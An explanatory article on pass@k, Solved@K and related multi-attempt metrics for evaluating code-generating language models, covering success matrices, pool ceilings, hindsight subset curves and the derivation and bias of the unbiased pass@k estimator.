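# Solved@K and pass@k: estimating success over many sampled programs

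## Sampling many programs and testing them

Pass@k and Solved@K measure how well a language model does at a task when it may try more than once. They come from code generation, where a model writes a program from a description. Someone who needs a working program can ask for ten versions, run each against a set of tests, and keep any that pass. The score for k attempts is how often at least one version passes, and it rises as k grows.

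Such a curve is an estimate, because nobody can run a model an unlimited number of times. Evaluators usually generate a fixed set of attempts once and calculate every point of the curve from it. The estimate's reliability depends on how the attempts were generated and how they are used in the calculation.

### Why one prompt gives many programs

A language model writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of words or code. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model then picks one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Two runs on the same prompt may first differ at the fifth token and produce programs with quite different logic. *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine et al., 2026) describes a model as a probability distribution over whole programs, and each attempt as an independent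 draw from it.

A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two candidate tokens become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Another common setting, top-p, excludes unlikely tokens. With top-p at 0.95, the software draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95.

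The best temperature depends on the number of attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, reports that a version with 679 million parameters scored best at temperature 0.2 with one attempt and at 0.8 with a hundred. Higher temperatures make the attempts more diverse, which helps when there are many attempts and only one has to work. A curve computed from a single pool of attempts shows results for one temperature throughout, even where another temperature would have scored better.

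At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding and is unrelated to the greedy choice of attempts from a pool. It should in principle give the same program every time, but *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that temperature 0 reduced the variation without removing it. The cause was disputed, and floating-point arithmetic on graphics processors was one possibility.

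### From tests to a success matrix

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. HumanEval, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues released with Codex, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every test for its problem. Earlier evaluations mostly compared the text of a generated program with the text of a reference solution. Chen and colleagues objected that a correct program can look nothing like the reference and an incorrect one can closely resemble it. They ran the generated programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because untested code from a model may do damage.

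An item is one benchmark task together with its tests, and M is the number of items. An attempt, or sample, is one program the model wrote for an item. The pool is the fixed set of n attempts per item from which the analyst computes everything else. A success matrix holds the results, with a row for each item, a column for each attempt, and a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail.

An appendix to the Codex paper shows eight randomly chosen HumanEval problems, each with eight attempts by the 12-billion-parameter Codex at temperature 0.8, and marks every attempt as correct or wrong. The table below records these results, and its last column gives c, the number of correct attempts in each row.

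| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| words_string | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| is_prime | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| add_elements | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| vowels_count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| multiply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| even_odd_palindrome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
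| longest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| x_or_y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 11 of the 64 attempts (17%) pass, but five of the eight items have at least one success. Five is therefore the pool ceiling, the most items that any method of choosing attempts from this pool can solve.

A model may be able to solve an item even if its row is all zeros. Each item has a true success rate p, the chance that a fresh attempt passes, and the matrix shows only a few attempts. Chen and colleagues give success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for three other HumanEval problems. At p = 0.005, a model would fail all eight attempts about 96% of the time.

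When the draws are independent, the fifth attempt at *is_prime* and the fifth attempt at *longest* share only their column number, and shuffling the entries within a row would lose no information about the model.

The matrix also leaves out the programs themselves. The *words_string* problem asks for a string to be split at commas and spaces. Three of the eight attempts are the same single line, which splits only at spaces, but they appear in the matrix as three separate zeros. Passing programs can repeat one another too. Le Bronnec and colleagues point out that two models can have similar pass@k scores even if one keeps producing near-copies of a solution and the other produces several different ones.

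### Where the measure came from

Scoring a program generator by what it achieves within a limited number of tries predates Codex. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description in ordinary English, into C++. A translation model proposed up to 100 candidates for each line. A search then combined the candidates into whole programs, starting with the most probable combination, and compiled and tested them one at a time. The paper reported the "success rate at B", the share of test examples for which the system produced an accepted program within B trials. With 100 trials, the rate rose to 44.7%, from about a quarter for the single most probable translation. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) used the same data and also counted the problems solved within B attempts.

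Chen and colleagues credit Kulal and colleagues with pass@k, which they describe as generating k programs per problem and counting the problem as solved if any of them passes. Kulal and colleagues' 2019 paper used a similar procedure, but it does not use the name, and the procedure differed in two ways. Its trials were successive candidates in a ranked search, so the hundredth was by design a less probable guess than the first, whereas each Codex sample has the same chance of success regardless of order. The 2019 system also had to submit one final program, which was then run on hidden tests that the search had not used.

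The Codex paper introduced a way to estimate the score for a budget of k attempts per problem from a larger pool of attempts. A score from exactly k attempts "can have high variance", so Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the successes, and used a formula to estimate the score for budgets up to k = 100. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred.

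That second figure assumes that somebody can recognize the working program. In the paper's results for Codex-S, a version further trained on standalone functions, most of the gain from repeated sampling depended on having unit tests to do this. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and the tests to select a working program. When the researchers instead picked the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

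The measure became routine within about a year. *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 27 models for code and compared results on HumanEval at k = 1, 10 and 100. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 led the table with 47.0%, 74.9% and 92.1%. Current models are far stronger, but their scores are computed in almost the same way.

### Where researchers use it now

Code is still the most natural use for k-attempt scores. In 2026, Le Bronnec and colleagues drew 200 programs per prompt, as the Codex team had done in 2021. Researchers now also train models to improve pass@k. In the usual form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model generates answers, an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Some of the newer methods that Le Bronnec and colleagues compare make pass@k the training objective by rewarding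 a group of programs if any one of them passes.

In mathematics, a checker compares final answers instead of running tests. *LUMOS* (2026) calls pass@k a standard metric in this field. The number of sampled responses can be small. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses eight responses per question and values of k up to eight, so at k = 8 each question contributes either a 0 or a 1. A right answer can also come from wrong reasoning, and this risk grows with the number of guesses.

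Pass@k probably matters most at present in arguments about what reinforcement learning does to a model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, code and visual reasoning before and after this training. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds, leading by about 9 percentage points at k = 128 on one mathematics benchmark. The paper concluded that training had made correct answers more likely without adding new reasoning, and had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

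*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tests the same idea on 29 school mathematics problems that a base model failed under greedy decoding and the trained model solved. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the base model solved all 29, with pass@k rising from 0.235 at k = 1 to 1.00 at k = 64. This is good evidence about those 29 problems, but they are few and come from an easy benchmark. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for a different style of training. It also bases its argument on whole pass@k curves, with emphasis on large k, where much of this dispute lies.

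Evaluators of agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, run repeated trials because the same agent may pass a task in one trial and fail it in the next. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends pass@k when one success is enough and pass^k when every trial must succeed. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has a 98% chance of at least one success in three trials and a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

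### The statistical terms

The *quantity to be estimated* is a property of the model that nobody observes directly, and the *estimate* is the number an analyst computes from data. For *is_prime*, the quantity might be p, and the estimate from the matrix is 3/8 = 0.375.

It helps to specify which quantity is being estimated. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has wider error margins because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two models may differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second.

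The *bias* of an estimate is the average it would have over many repetitions of the experiment, minus the true value. If p is 0.30 and a formula would give 0.27 on average, its bias is −0.03, and averaging over more repetitions would not remove it.

*Variance* measures how much the estimate scatters around its average across repetitions. For the share of passes among n independent attempts, it equals p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.375, the variance is 0.029 for eight attempts and 0.0012 for two hundred.

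The *standard error* is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the score. In the same example, it is 0.17 for eight attempts and 0.034 for two hundred. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range computed by a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the textbook interval for average scores, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a model gets one attempt at each of HumanEval's 164 problems and passes 80% of them, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points and the interval runs from about 74% to 86%. Many published differences between models are smaller than the width of that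 interval.

The *bootstrap* estimates the same kind of scatter by computer, without a formula. The analyst treats the data as a stand-in for the unknown source, draws a new data set of the same size from it with replacement, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. One such draw from the eight results for *is_prime* might pick attempts 4, 4, 7, 1, 8, 2, 6 and 3, which contain four passes and give a rate of 0.5. Over many draws, the rates have a standard deviation of about 0.17, which agrees with the formula.

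Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions and reserves it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. A pass@k score at one budget is still an average over items. The bootstrap is more tempting for a whole curve computed from one pool, or for a score that depends on which attempts the analyst chose, because both are harder to handle. It can resample attempts, items or both, and that choice determines which uncertainty the result describes.

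## What "solved within K attempts" can mean

Suppose three programs, A, B and C, each run on the same six items. A solves items 1, 2, 4 and 5, B solves 1, 2 and 3, and C solves 4, 5 and 6. In the success matrix below, c is the number of successes in each row.

| Item | A | B | C | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
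| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

"Solved within two attempts" can describe several different numbers. Two attempts solve five items if A and B came first, and six if B and C did. A pair drawn at random solves 5.33 on average. The phrase can also describe the number of items that two new programs from the same model would solve, which the matrix can help to estimate but not determine.

"Solved within K attempts" can refer to at least six different quantities. They differ in which attempts count, and this determines whether the result describes the pool of sampled programs or the model that generated them.

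| Quantity | Attempts that count | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival-order count | The first K in the pool | This pool, in this order |
| Random-subset average | Every set of K attempts in the pool, averaged | This pool, in any order |
| pass@k | k fresh, independent attempts | The model |
| Best-subset curve | The K attempts that together solve the most items | This pool |
| Greedy curve | K attempts added one at a time, each solving the most items still unsolved | This pool |
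| Pool ceiling | All n attempts | This pool |

"The model" here includes its prompt, temperature and other settings, and the score still refers to one fixed set of items.

### Order of arrival and random subsets

The arrival-order count needs no formula, but it depends on luck. In the Codex paper's table of eight HumanEval problems, the first attempt solves two problems and the next two attempts add none. The fourth raises the count to four and the fifth to five, where it stays. The attempts were independent draws from the same model under the same settings, so any other order was equally likely.

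The random-subset average removes the effect of arrival order. For the Codex table, the average is 1.38 items at K = 1 (compared with 2 when counted in arrival order), 3.21 at K = 3 (compared with 2) and 4.20 at K = 5 (compared with 5).

With programs A, B and C, the average number of items solved at K = 1 is (4 + 3 + 3)/3 = 3.33. At K = 2, A and B together solve five items, A and C solve five, and B and C solve six, so the average over the three pairs is 16/3 = 5.33. At K = 3, the only subset is the whole pool, which solves all six.

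Counting by item gives the same result. Items 1, 2, 4 and 5 have two successes each, so every pair solves them. Items 3 and 6 have one success each, so two of the three pairs solve each one. The total is 4 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 5.33. An analyst can therefore compute the total from c for each row, without listing the subsets.

The choice between the two quantities can change a ranking. *Learning How to Cube* (Erata, Kouteili and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to split hard logic problems into parts that a conventional solver can finish. It ran each method five times on 100 problems and reported both versions of the curve as pass@k. In the first run, the final model solved 46 problems and a strong hand-designed rule solved 52. Over five runs, they averaged 47.4 and 51.6, so the ranking stayed the same but the gap was 4.2 problems instead of 6.

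Two versions of their own model rank differently by first run and by average. The version that had completed only the first of two training stages solved 49 problems in its first run, against 46 for the final model, but it averaged 46.0 against the final model's 47.4. The first runs alone would suggest that the second stage had made the model worse. At K = 5 the two kinds of curve agree, because there is only one way to choose five runs from five.

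### The pool and the model

The name pass@k also has two meanings. Le Bronnec and colleagues define it as an expectation over k fresh programs from the model, then estimate it from a larger pool. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes it as the fraction of tasks that would have at least one success if an evaluator randomly selected k of the attempts already made for each task. Zan and colleagues also describe picking k programs at random from the n generated, as do Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *CoderUJB*, a benchmark of Java programming tasks.

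All of them calculate the same number, which describes the finished pool exactly but is only an estimate, with some error, for the model.

If we knew the true success rates, we wouldn't need a pool of samples. An item with success rate p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the benchmark score is the average over items. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) uses this formula to compare two hypothetical models on three problems. The first model has success rates of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second has 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. At k = 1, the first model scores 53% and the second 13%. At k = 20, the second model leads with 84% to the first model's 67%, because the first model still almost always fails the first problem.

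A pool may not show such differences at all. An item whose sampled attempts all failed adds nothing to any curve computed from the pool, but if its success rate is 0.005, the model has a 39% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred fresh attempts.

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, reports pass^k, the share of k-attempt subsets in which every attempt succeeds. It interprets this share as the probability that k fresh attempts all succeed, but only if the attempts are independent and come from the same distribution, given the task and a fixed configuration. Pass@k needs the same condition to describe the model as well as the pool. If a provider updated the model halfway through an evaluation, the subset average would still describe the pool correctly, but it would mix results from two models.

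### The pool ceiling

At K = n, every curve computed from the pool reaches the ceiling, which is the share of tasks solved in at least one attempt, because all n attempts are used. *Think Before You Act* (2026), for example, uses three runs per task to test a method of checking an agent's actions, so its pass@3 is the share of tasks that the agent solved in at least one run.

Researchers use several names for the ceiling. Zeng and colleagues call it count@n and report it as a number of problems. Given 20 attempts at each of 238 function-writing problems, the model CodeLlama-13B solved 90 (37.8%) at least once. Its pass@1 was 21.9% and its pass@10 was 34.9%.

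*Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (Abualazm, Aboelhassan and Wassal, 2026) uses the name coverage@10 for the same yes-or-no result with ten attempts. The paper studies models that reconstruct source code from compiled programs. In one experiment, a model solved far more tasks across five random seeds than in a typical run. It solved an average of 4.8 out of 174 tasks per seed, but 15 under at least one seed and only one under all five.

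The ceiling depends on the size of the pool. An item with p = 0.005 usually goes unsolved in eight attempts, but it has a 63% chance of counting towards the ceiling when n = 200. A comparison of two models' ceilings is fair only if both pools have the same number of attempts per item. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (2025) counts the problems solved at least once across 36 restarts, a standard that is much easier to meet than solving them at least once across five.

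Even with equal pools, the ceiling does not show how often a model succeeds. In one of the two settings in *Bank-World*, the models labelled Sol and Grok each failed five of the 25 tasks in all eight attempts, so both have a ceiling of 20. But Sol passed eight tasks on every attempt, compared with one for Grok.

In research on choosing between algorithms, the "virtual best solver" is a similar upper limit. It is an imaginary solver that uses the best available method on each problem, chosen with hindsight. *Non-Contiguous Channel Allocation in Multi-Beam Satellites* (2026) reports a system that beats the virtual best solver by up to 4.9% on five problem instances under one objective. This is possible because the limit applies only to selecting from existing results. Besides its individual solution methods, the system has an assembly step that can produce new results.

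### Choosing attempts with hindsight

The best-subset curve gives the largest number of items that any K attempts in the pool solve together, using the same K attempts for every item. With programs A, B and C, it is four at K = 1, where A does best, and six at K = 2, where B and C together solve every item.

*SpecAHD* (2026), which uses language models to design programs for large routing problems, makes a choice of this kind. It selects a limited set of programs from a pool it has already evaluated. Its objective uses the best selected program's score on each task and also includes a term for the programs' individual quality. Without that term, and with scores of only 0 or 1, the objective becomes the share of tasks that at least one selected program solves, which is what a best-subset curve plots.

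Checking every subset soon becomes impractical, so analysts often use the greedy curve instead. They start with the attempt that solves the most items, then repeatedly add the one that solves the most remaining items.

Both curves require the analyst to see the results before choosing attempts. They validly describe what the pool contains, but K fresh attempts from the model are not selected this way.

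### When a column is a real object

Whether these two curves mean anything depends on how the evaluators built the matrix. In HumanEval evaluations, the model generates new attempts for each item, so the column numbers only label the attempts.

The six-item matrix shows what goes wrong if an analyst treats such labels as real. Suppose its 18 entries came from 18 different programs, three for each item. The analyst can then reorder the entries within any row without changing the evidence. Every row contains at least one success, so the analyst can fill the first column with successes. The best single column then solves six items instead of four, and the arrival-order count changes from 4, 5 and 6 to 6, 6 and 6. The random-subset averages stay at 3.33, 5.33 and 6 because they depend only on the row totals.

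When each item has its own fresh attempts, an analyst choosing in hindsight could choose a different attempt for each item. The analyst would pick a passing program wherever the pool has one and reach the ceiling at K = 1. A best-subset or greedy curve over the columns of such a matrix therefore has no useful interpretation.

In the second design, one program runs on many items, as A, B and C do. This is common when language models write solvers for optimization problems. In *Memory-Guided Tree Search with Cross-Branch Knowledge Transfer for LLM Solver Synthesis* (2026), a solver is a single Python program, and one execution runs it on every instance in a development set. Each column of the matrix in this design is a program that somebody can keep, so choosing two columns means choosing two programs to use together.

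Keeping more than one program is useful in practice because a single program may suit some instances and not others, and a second with different strengths can cover some of the others. *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection* (2025) examines EoH, a system that generates one program for a whole class of problems. Given five test instances of a bin-packing problem, EoH could produce a program that beat Best Fit, a traditional packing rule. On 94,500 more varied instances, its program did almost exactly as well as Best Fit.

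The two designs also require different numbers of programs for the same K. With K = 100, HumanEval requires 16,400 programs because each of its 164 problems gets its own samples, whereas a design that runs each program on every item needs only 100. *Using Code Generation to Solve Open Instances of Combinatorial Design Problems* (2025) avoids confusion by listing the number of distinct open instances solved beside the total number of candidate programs.

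Run numbers and random seeds can look like real columns because each labels results for the whole benchmark. A useful test is whether a column's strengths should carry over to a new item. In the experiments of Erata and colleagues, the methods pass this test, but "run 3" of the language model does not, because another run would involve new random choices. Erata and colleagues paired one run of the hand-designed rule with one run of each other method and averaged over the available pairings. On average, two runs of the rule solved 52.3 problems, the rule and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 53.4, and the rule and AlphaMapleSAT, a search-based method, solved 57.0. A user can apply any of these pairs to a new problem.

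Pass@k makes sense in both designs. In the second, p is the chance that a newly generated program solves a given item, and the random-subset average still estimates the score. But one unusually good program raises the results on many items at once, so the results for different items are not independent.

### The label Solved@K and its relatives

Solved@K has no agreed definition, and the label is rare. *SwiftSolve* (Singh, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a system in which several language-model agents plan, write and time C++ programs for competitive programming tasks. The system may make up to three attempts at each task, and Solved@≤k is the fraction of a fixed list of 26 tasks that it solves within k attempts. It solved 16 tasks (61.54%) within one attempt, 20 (76.92%) within two and 21 (80.77%) within three.

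This is an arrival-order count, but here the order matters because the second and third attempts are replans that respond to what happened before. An average over random subsets would not describe how the system works. The denominator also matters, because Singh and colleagues give a second figure under almost the same label. This SOLVED@≤3 of 73.08% is 57 successes in 78 runs, with each of the 26 tasks run under three seeds.

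Several related labels also describe success by a given attempt. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) calls the share of problems solved by attempt k "acc@k". If a problem has several episodes, it averages over those episodes before averaging across problems. *A-ProS* (2026), which studies programming with feedback from several models, labels the first submission Itr₀, so the subscript is one less than the number of submissions.

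*HeuriGym* (2025) is a benchmark in which models write programs for optimization problems and revise them after feedback. It defines SOLVE_s@i as the share of instances that pass stage s within the first i iterations. At stage I, the program only has to run and handle its input and output. Stage II requires output in the right format within the time limit, and stage III requires a solution that satisfies every constraint. Even at stage III, "solved" means only that the solution is valid, and a separate score measures its quality.

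*Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (2024) distinguishes multi-trial metrics from multi-attempt metrics. It classes pass@k as multi-trial because the model repeats the same task. Multi-attempt metrics apply when a user changes the request after each failure, until the program works or the user gives up. One such metric is the average number of attempts, which was 1.6 in an experiment with ChatGPT.

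A budget can also limit how many programs someone may submit, as in a programming contest. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) therefore uses n@k, the percentage of problems solved with n submissions chosen from k sampled programs. These letters have different meanings in the usual pass@k formula. Pass@k is the special case k@k, in which the system submits every program it generates. The AlphaCode paper calls this "an upper bound metric for using k samples", because submitting only some of the k programs cannot solve more problems than submitting them all.

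## The unbiased pass@k estimator

An item with success rate p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)^k, but an evaluator knows only that c of n attempts passed. The standard estimate is the share of all k-attempt subsets of those n attempts that contain at least one success. Chen and colleagues brought this estimate to code models, but ecologists had published the same formula in 1971 to count species.

### Counting subsets

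A pool of n attempts contains C(n, k) different subsets of size k, where C(n, k) stands for n!/(k!(n − k)!). If c attempts pass, n − c fail. A subset contains no success only if all k of its members come from those failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such subsets. The share with at least one success is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

Hanchung Lee (2025), in *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, works through an example with ten attempts, three successes and k = 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts. Of these, C(7, 5) = 21 contain only failures, so the pass@5 estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

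Drawing the five attempts one at a time, without putting any back, gives the same number. The first draw is a failure with probability 7/10. If it fails, six failures remain among nine attempts, so the second is a failure with probability 6/9, and the next three with probabilities 5/8, 4/7 and 3/6. The probability that all five fail is the product, 1/12, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 1/12 ≈ 0.917.

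The plug-in estimate uses 7/10 at every step, which gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832. Chen and colleagues interpret this as drawing with replacement, so the same attempt can come up more than once. Five such draws from a pool of ten are all different only 30% of the time. They include about 4.1 different attempts on average, so the plug-in estimate in effect gives the model fewer tries than the budget allows.

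### Why the estimate is unbiased

In any one subset of k attempts, such as the first k in the pool, all the attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, because they are independent and each fails with probability 1 − p. If the subset scores 1 when it contains a success and 0 otherwise, its expected score is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is pass@k.

Every other subset of k samples also has an expected score of pass@k. The estimate is the average of all C(n, k) scores, so its expectation is pass@k too. The subsets overlap, so their scores are correlated, but correlation does not change the expectation of an average. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), which builds a training method on the estimator, proves the result this way.

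Chen and colleagues' own proof sums over the possible values of c. With independent attempts, c follows a binomial distribution: the probability of exactly i successes is C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i). The expected share of all-failure subsets is then the sum, for i from 0 to n − k, of

[C(n − i, k)/C(n, k)] × C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i).

Writing out the factorials shows that C(n − i, k) C(n, i)/C(n, k) equals C(n − k, i). Factoring (1 − p)^k out of the sum leaves the terms C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−k−i), which are the binomial probabilities for n − k attempts and add up to 1. The expected share of all-failure subsets is therefore (1 − p)^k.

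A case small enough to check by hand has three attempts, a budget of two and p = 0.5. The true pass@2 is 0.75.

| Successes c | Probability | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1 | 8/9 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.750 | 0.667 |

None of the four possible unbiased estimates equals 0.75. The estimator is right only on average over repeated experiments, and for a particular pool it may be further from the truth than the plug-in estimate. If p is 0.3 in Lee's example, the true pass@5 is 0.832, which is what the plug-in formula gives for three successes in ten. But the number of successes varies from pool to pool, and over all possible pools of ten the plug-in estimate averages 0.760, while the unbiased estimate averages 0.832.

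A benchmark score is the average of the item estimates, so it is unbiased too, even if the items have pools of different sizes. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), which studies evaluation with few attempts per item, proves this more general result and notes that the benchmark estimate is undefined if any item has fewer than k attempts.

### Why no other unbiased estimate varies less

A simple way to get an unbiased estimate of pass@k is to check whether any of the first k attempts passed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is wrong to call generating k attempts and checking for a success biased. The estimate does have high variance, and when n attempts are available, using only the first k wastes the other n − k.

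The subset average has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate, whatever the value of p. The argument has three steps.

Once we know c, the order of the results gives no further information about p, because all C(n, c) arrangements of c passes and n − c failures are equally likely whatever the value of p. Statisticians call c a *sufficient* statistic for p. *Sufficiency and Unbiased Estimation*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, uses the success count as its opening example.

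Averaging an unbiased estimate that depends on the order of attempts over all arrangements with the same c leaves its expectation unchanged. Its variance cannot increase, because averaging removes the scatter that came from the order alone. This is the Rao–Blackwell theorem applied to squared error. For the estimate that uses the first k attempts, the average is the probability that k randomly chosen positions include at least one success, which is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

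It remains to rule out that some other starting point would lead to a different and better function of c. Suppose two functions of c are both unbiased, and let h(c) be the difference between them. Its expectation is zero for every p:

h(0)(1 − p)^n + h(1) n p(1 − p)^(n−1) + … + h(n) p^n = 0.

The left side is a polynomial in p, and a polynomial that is zero everywhere has only zero coefficients. The constant term is h(0), so h(0) = 0. The coefficient of p is then n × h(1), so h(1) = 0, and repeating this reasoning shows that every value up to h(n) is zero. The two functions are therefore identical. *STAT 801*, a set of lecture notes on mathematical statistics, uses this argument to show that c/n is the only function of the count that is an unbiased estimator of p itself.

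This last step relies on a property called *completeness*. The Lehmann–Scheffé theorem combines completeness with sufficiency to give a unique best unbiased estimate. Lengyel's *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter* shows that the best unbiased estimate of p^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k). Swapping successes and failures gives the estimate of (1 − p)^k used in pass@k.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, calls the pass@k estimator a classical U-statistic. A U-statistic applies a function to every subset of k observations and averages the results. For pass@k, the function returns 1 if any attempt in the subset passed and 0 otherwise. A V-statistic also includes selections that repeat an observation, and for pass@k it is the plug-in estimate.

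All of this assumes binomial sampling, in which the attempts at an item are independent and share one success rate.

### Why the pool needs at least k attempts

The formula stops at k = n because no estimate from n attempts can be unbiased for pass@k when k is larger than n. An estimate from n attempts assigns a number to each possible pattern of passes and failures. Its expectation is the sum of those numbers multiplied by the probabilities of the patterns. Each probability is a product of n factors, each equal to p or 1 − p, so the expectation is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. But pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which has degree k. Two polynomials that agree for every p between 0 and 1 must have the same coefficients, so the expectation cannot equal pass@k for every p when k is larger than n.

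With one attempt and a budget of two, for example, an estimator assigns a value a to a failure and b to a success. Its expectation, a(1 − p) + bp, is linear in p, while the target, 2p − p², is quadratic. Matching the target at p = 0 and p = 1 requires a = 0 and b = 1, but then the estimate averages 0.5 at p = 0.5, where the target is 0.75.

Lengyel credits the general result to Kolmogorov, who proved in 1950 that a function of p has an unbiased estimate from n yes-or-no trials if and only if it is a polynomial of degree n or less. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that when items are drawn at random from a larger population, even an unlimited number of them with n attempts each does not in general determine pass@k for k above n. Estimating pass@k for those values of k therefore requires further assumptions.

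### How far the plug-in estimate falls short

The observed rate c/n is an unbiased estimate of p, but the plug-in formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k is biased downwards for k of 2 or more. Its graph flattens as c/n rises, so an observed rate that is too low reduces the result by more than an equally large error upwards raises it. For example, if c/n is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, the plug-in estimates for k = 2 are 0.36 and 0.64, which average 0.50. The true value, at p = 0.3, is 0.51.

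By Jensen's inequality, the average output of a function that bends downwards is no larger than its output at the average input. The plug-in estimate is therefore below pass@k on average whenever k is at least 2 and p is strictly between 0 and 1.

Drawing the samples one at a time leads to the same conclusion without Jensen's inequality. After the first draw, each factor in the unbiased estimate's failure probability, such as 6/9 or 5/8, is smaller than the 7/10 that the plug-in estimate keeps using. So for the same c, the plug-in estimate never exceeds the unbiased one, which is right on average.

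For k = 2, the average shortfall is exactly p(1 − p)/n, the variance of c/n. For larger k and a large enough pool, it is approximately k(k − 1)p(1 − p)^(k−1)/(2n). This approximation halves when n doubles and is largest at p = 1/k.

For an item with p = 0.01 and a budget of k = 100, the true pass@k is 0.634. The unbiased estimate averages 0.634 at every pool size in the table below.

| Pool size n | Average plug-in estimate | Bias |
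|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.471 | −0.163 |
| 200 | 0.547 | −0.087 |
| 500 | 0.598 | −0.036 |
| 1,000 | 0.616 | −0.018 |

The second row matches the pool size and largest budget of the Codex evaluation, where the plug-in formula would have understated pass@k for such an item by almost 9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues report that some gap remains even when n is more than five times k. They also warn that more samples alone can make results look better. In this example, enlarging the pool from 100 attempts to 1,000 would raise the average estimate from 47% to 62% with no change in the model.

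This is close to the worst case for k = 100, because p = 1/k. An item with p = 0.5 will almost certainly have a success within a hundred attempts, and its plug-in estimate has almost no bias. The bias in a benchmark score depends on how many items have success rates near 1/k, so two models with the same pool size can have quite different biases.

For pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, the bias goes the other way. The function x^k is convex, so the plug-in estimate (c/n)^k is too high on average, as *Few Trials, Many Metrics* shows. With three successes in ten attempts and k = 2, the plug-in estimate is 0.09, while the unbiased estimate C(3, 2)/C(10, 2) is 0.067. An evaluator who uses plug-in formulas for both scores will tend to understate what an agent can achieve with retries and overstate its reliability.

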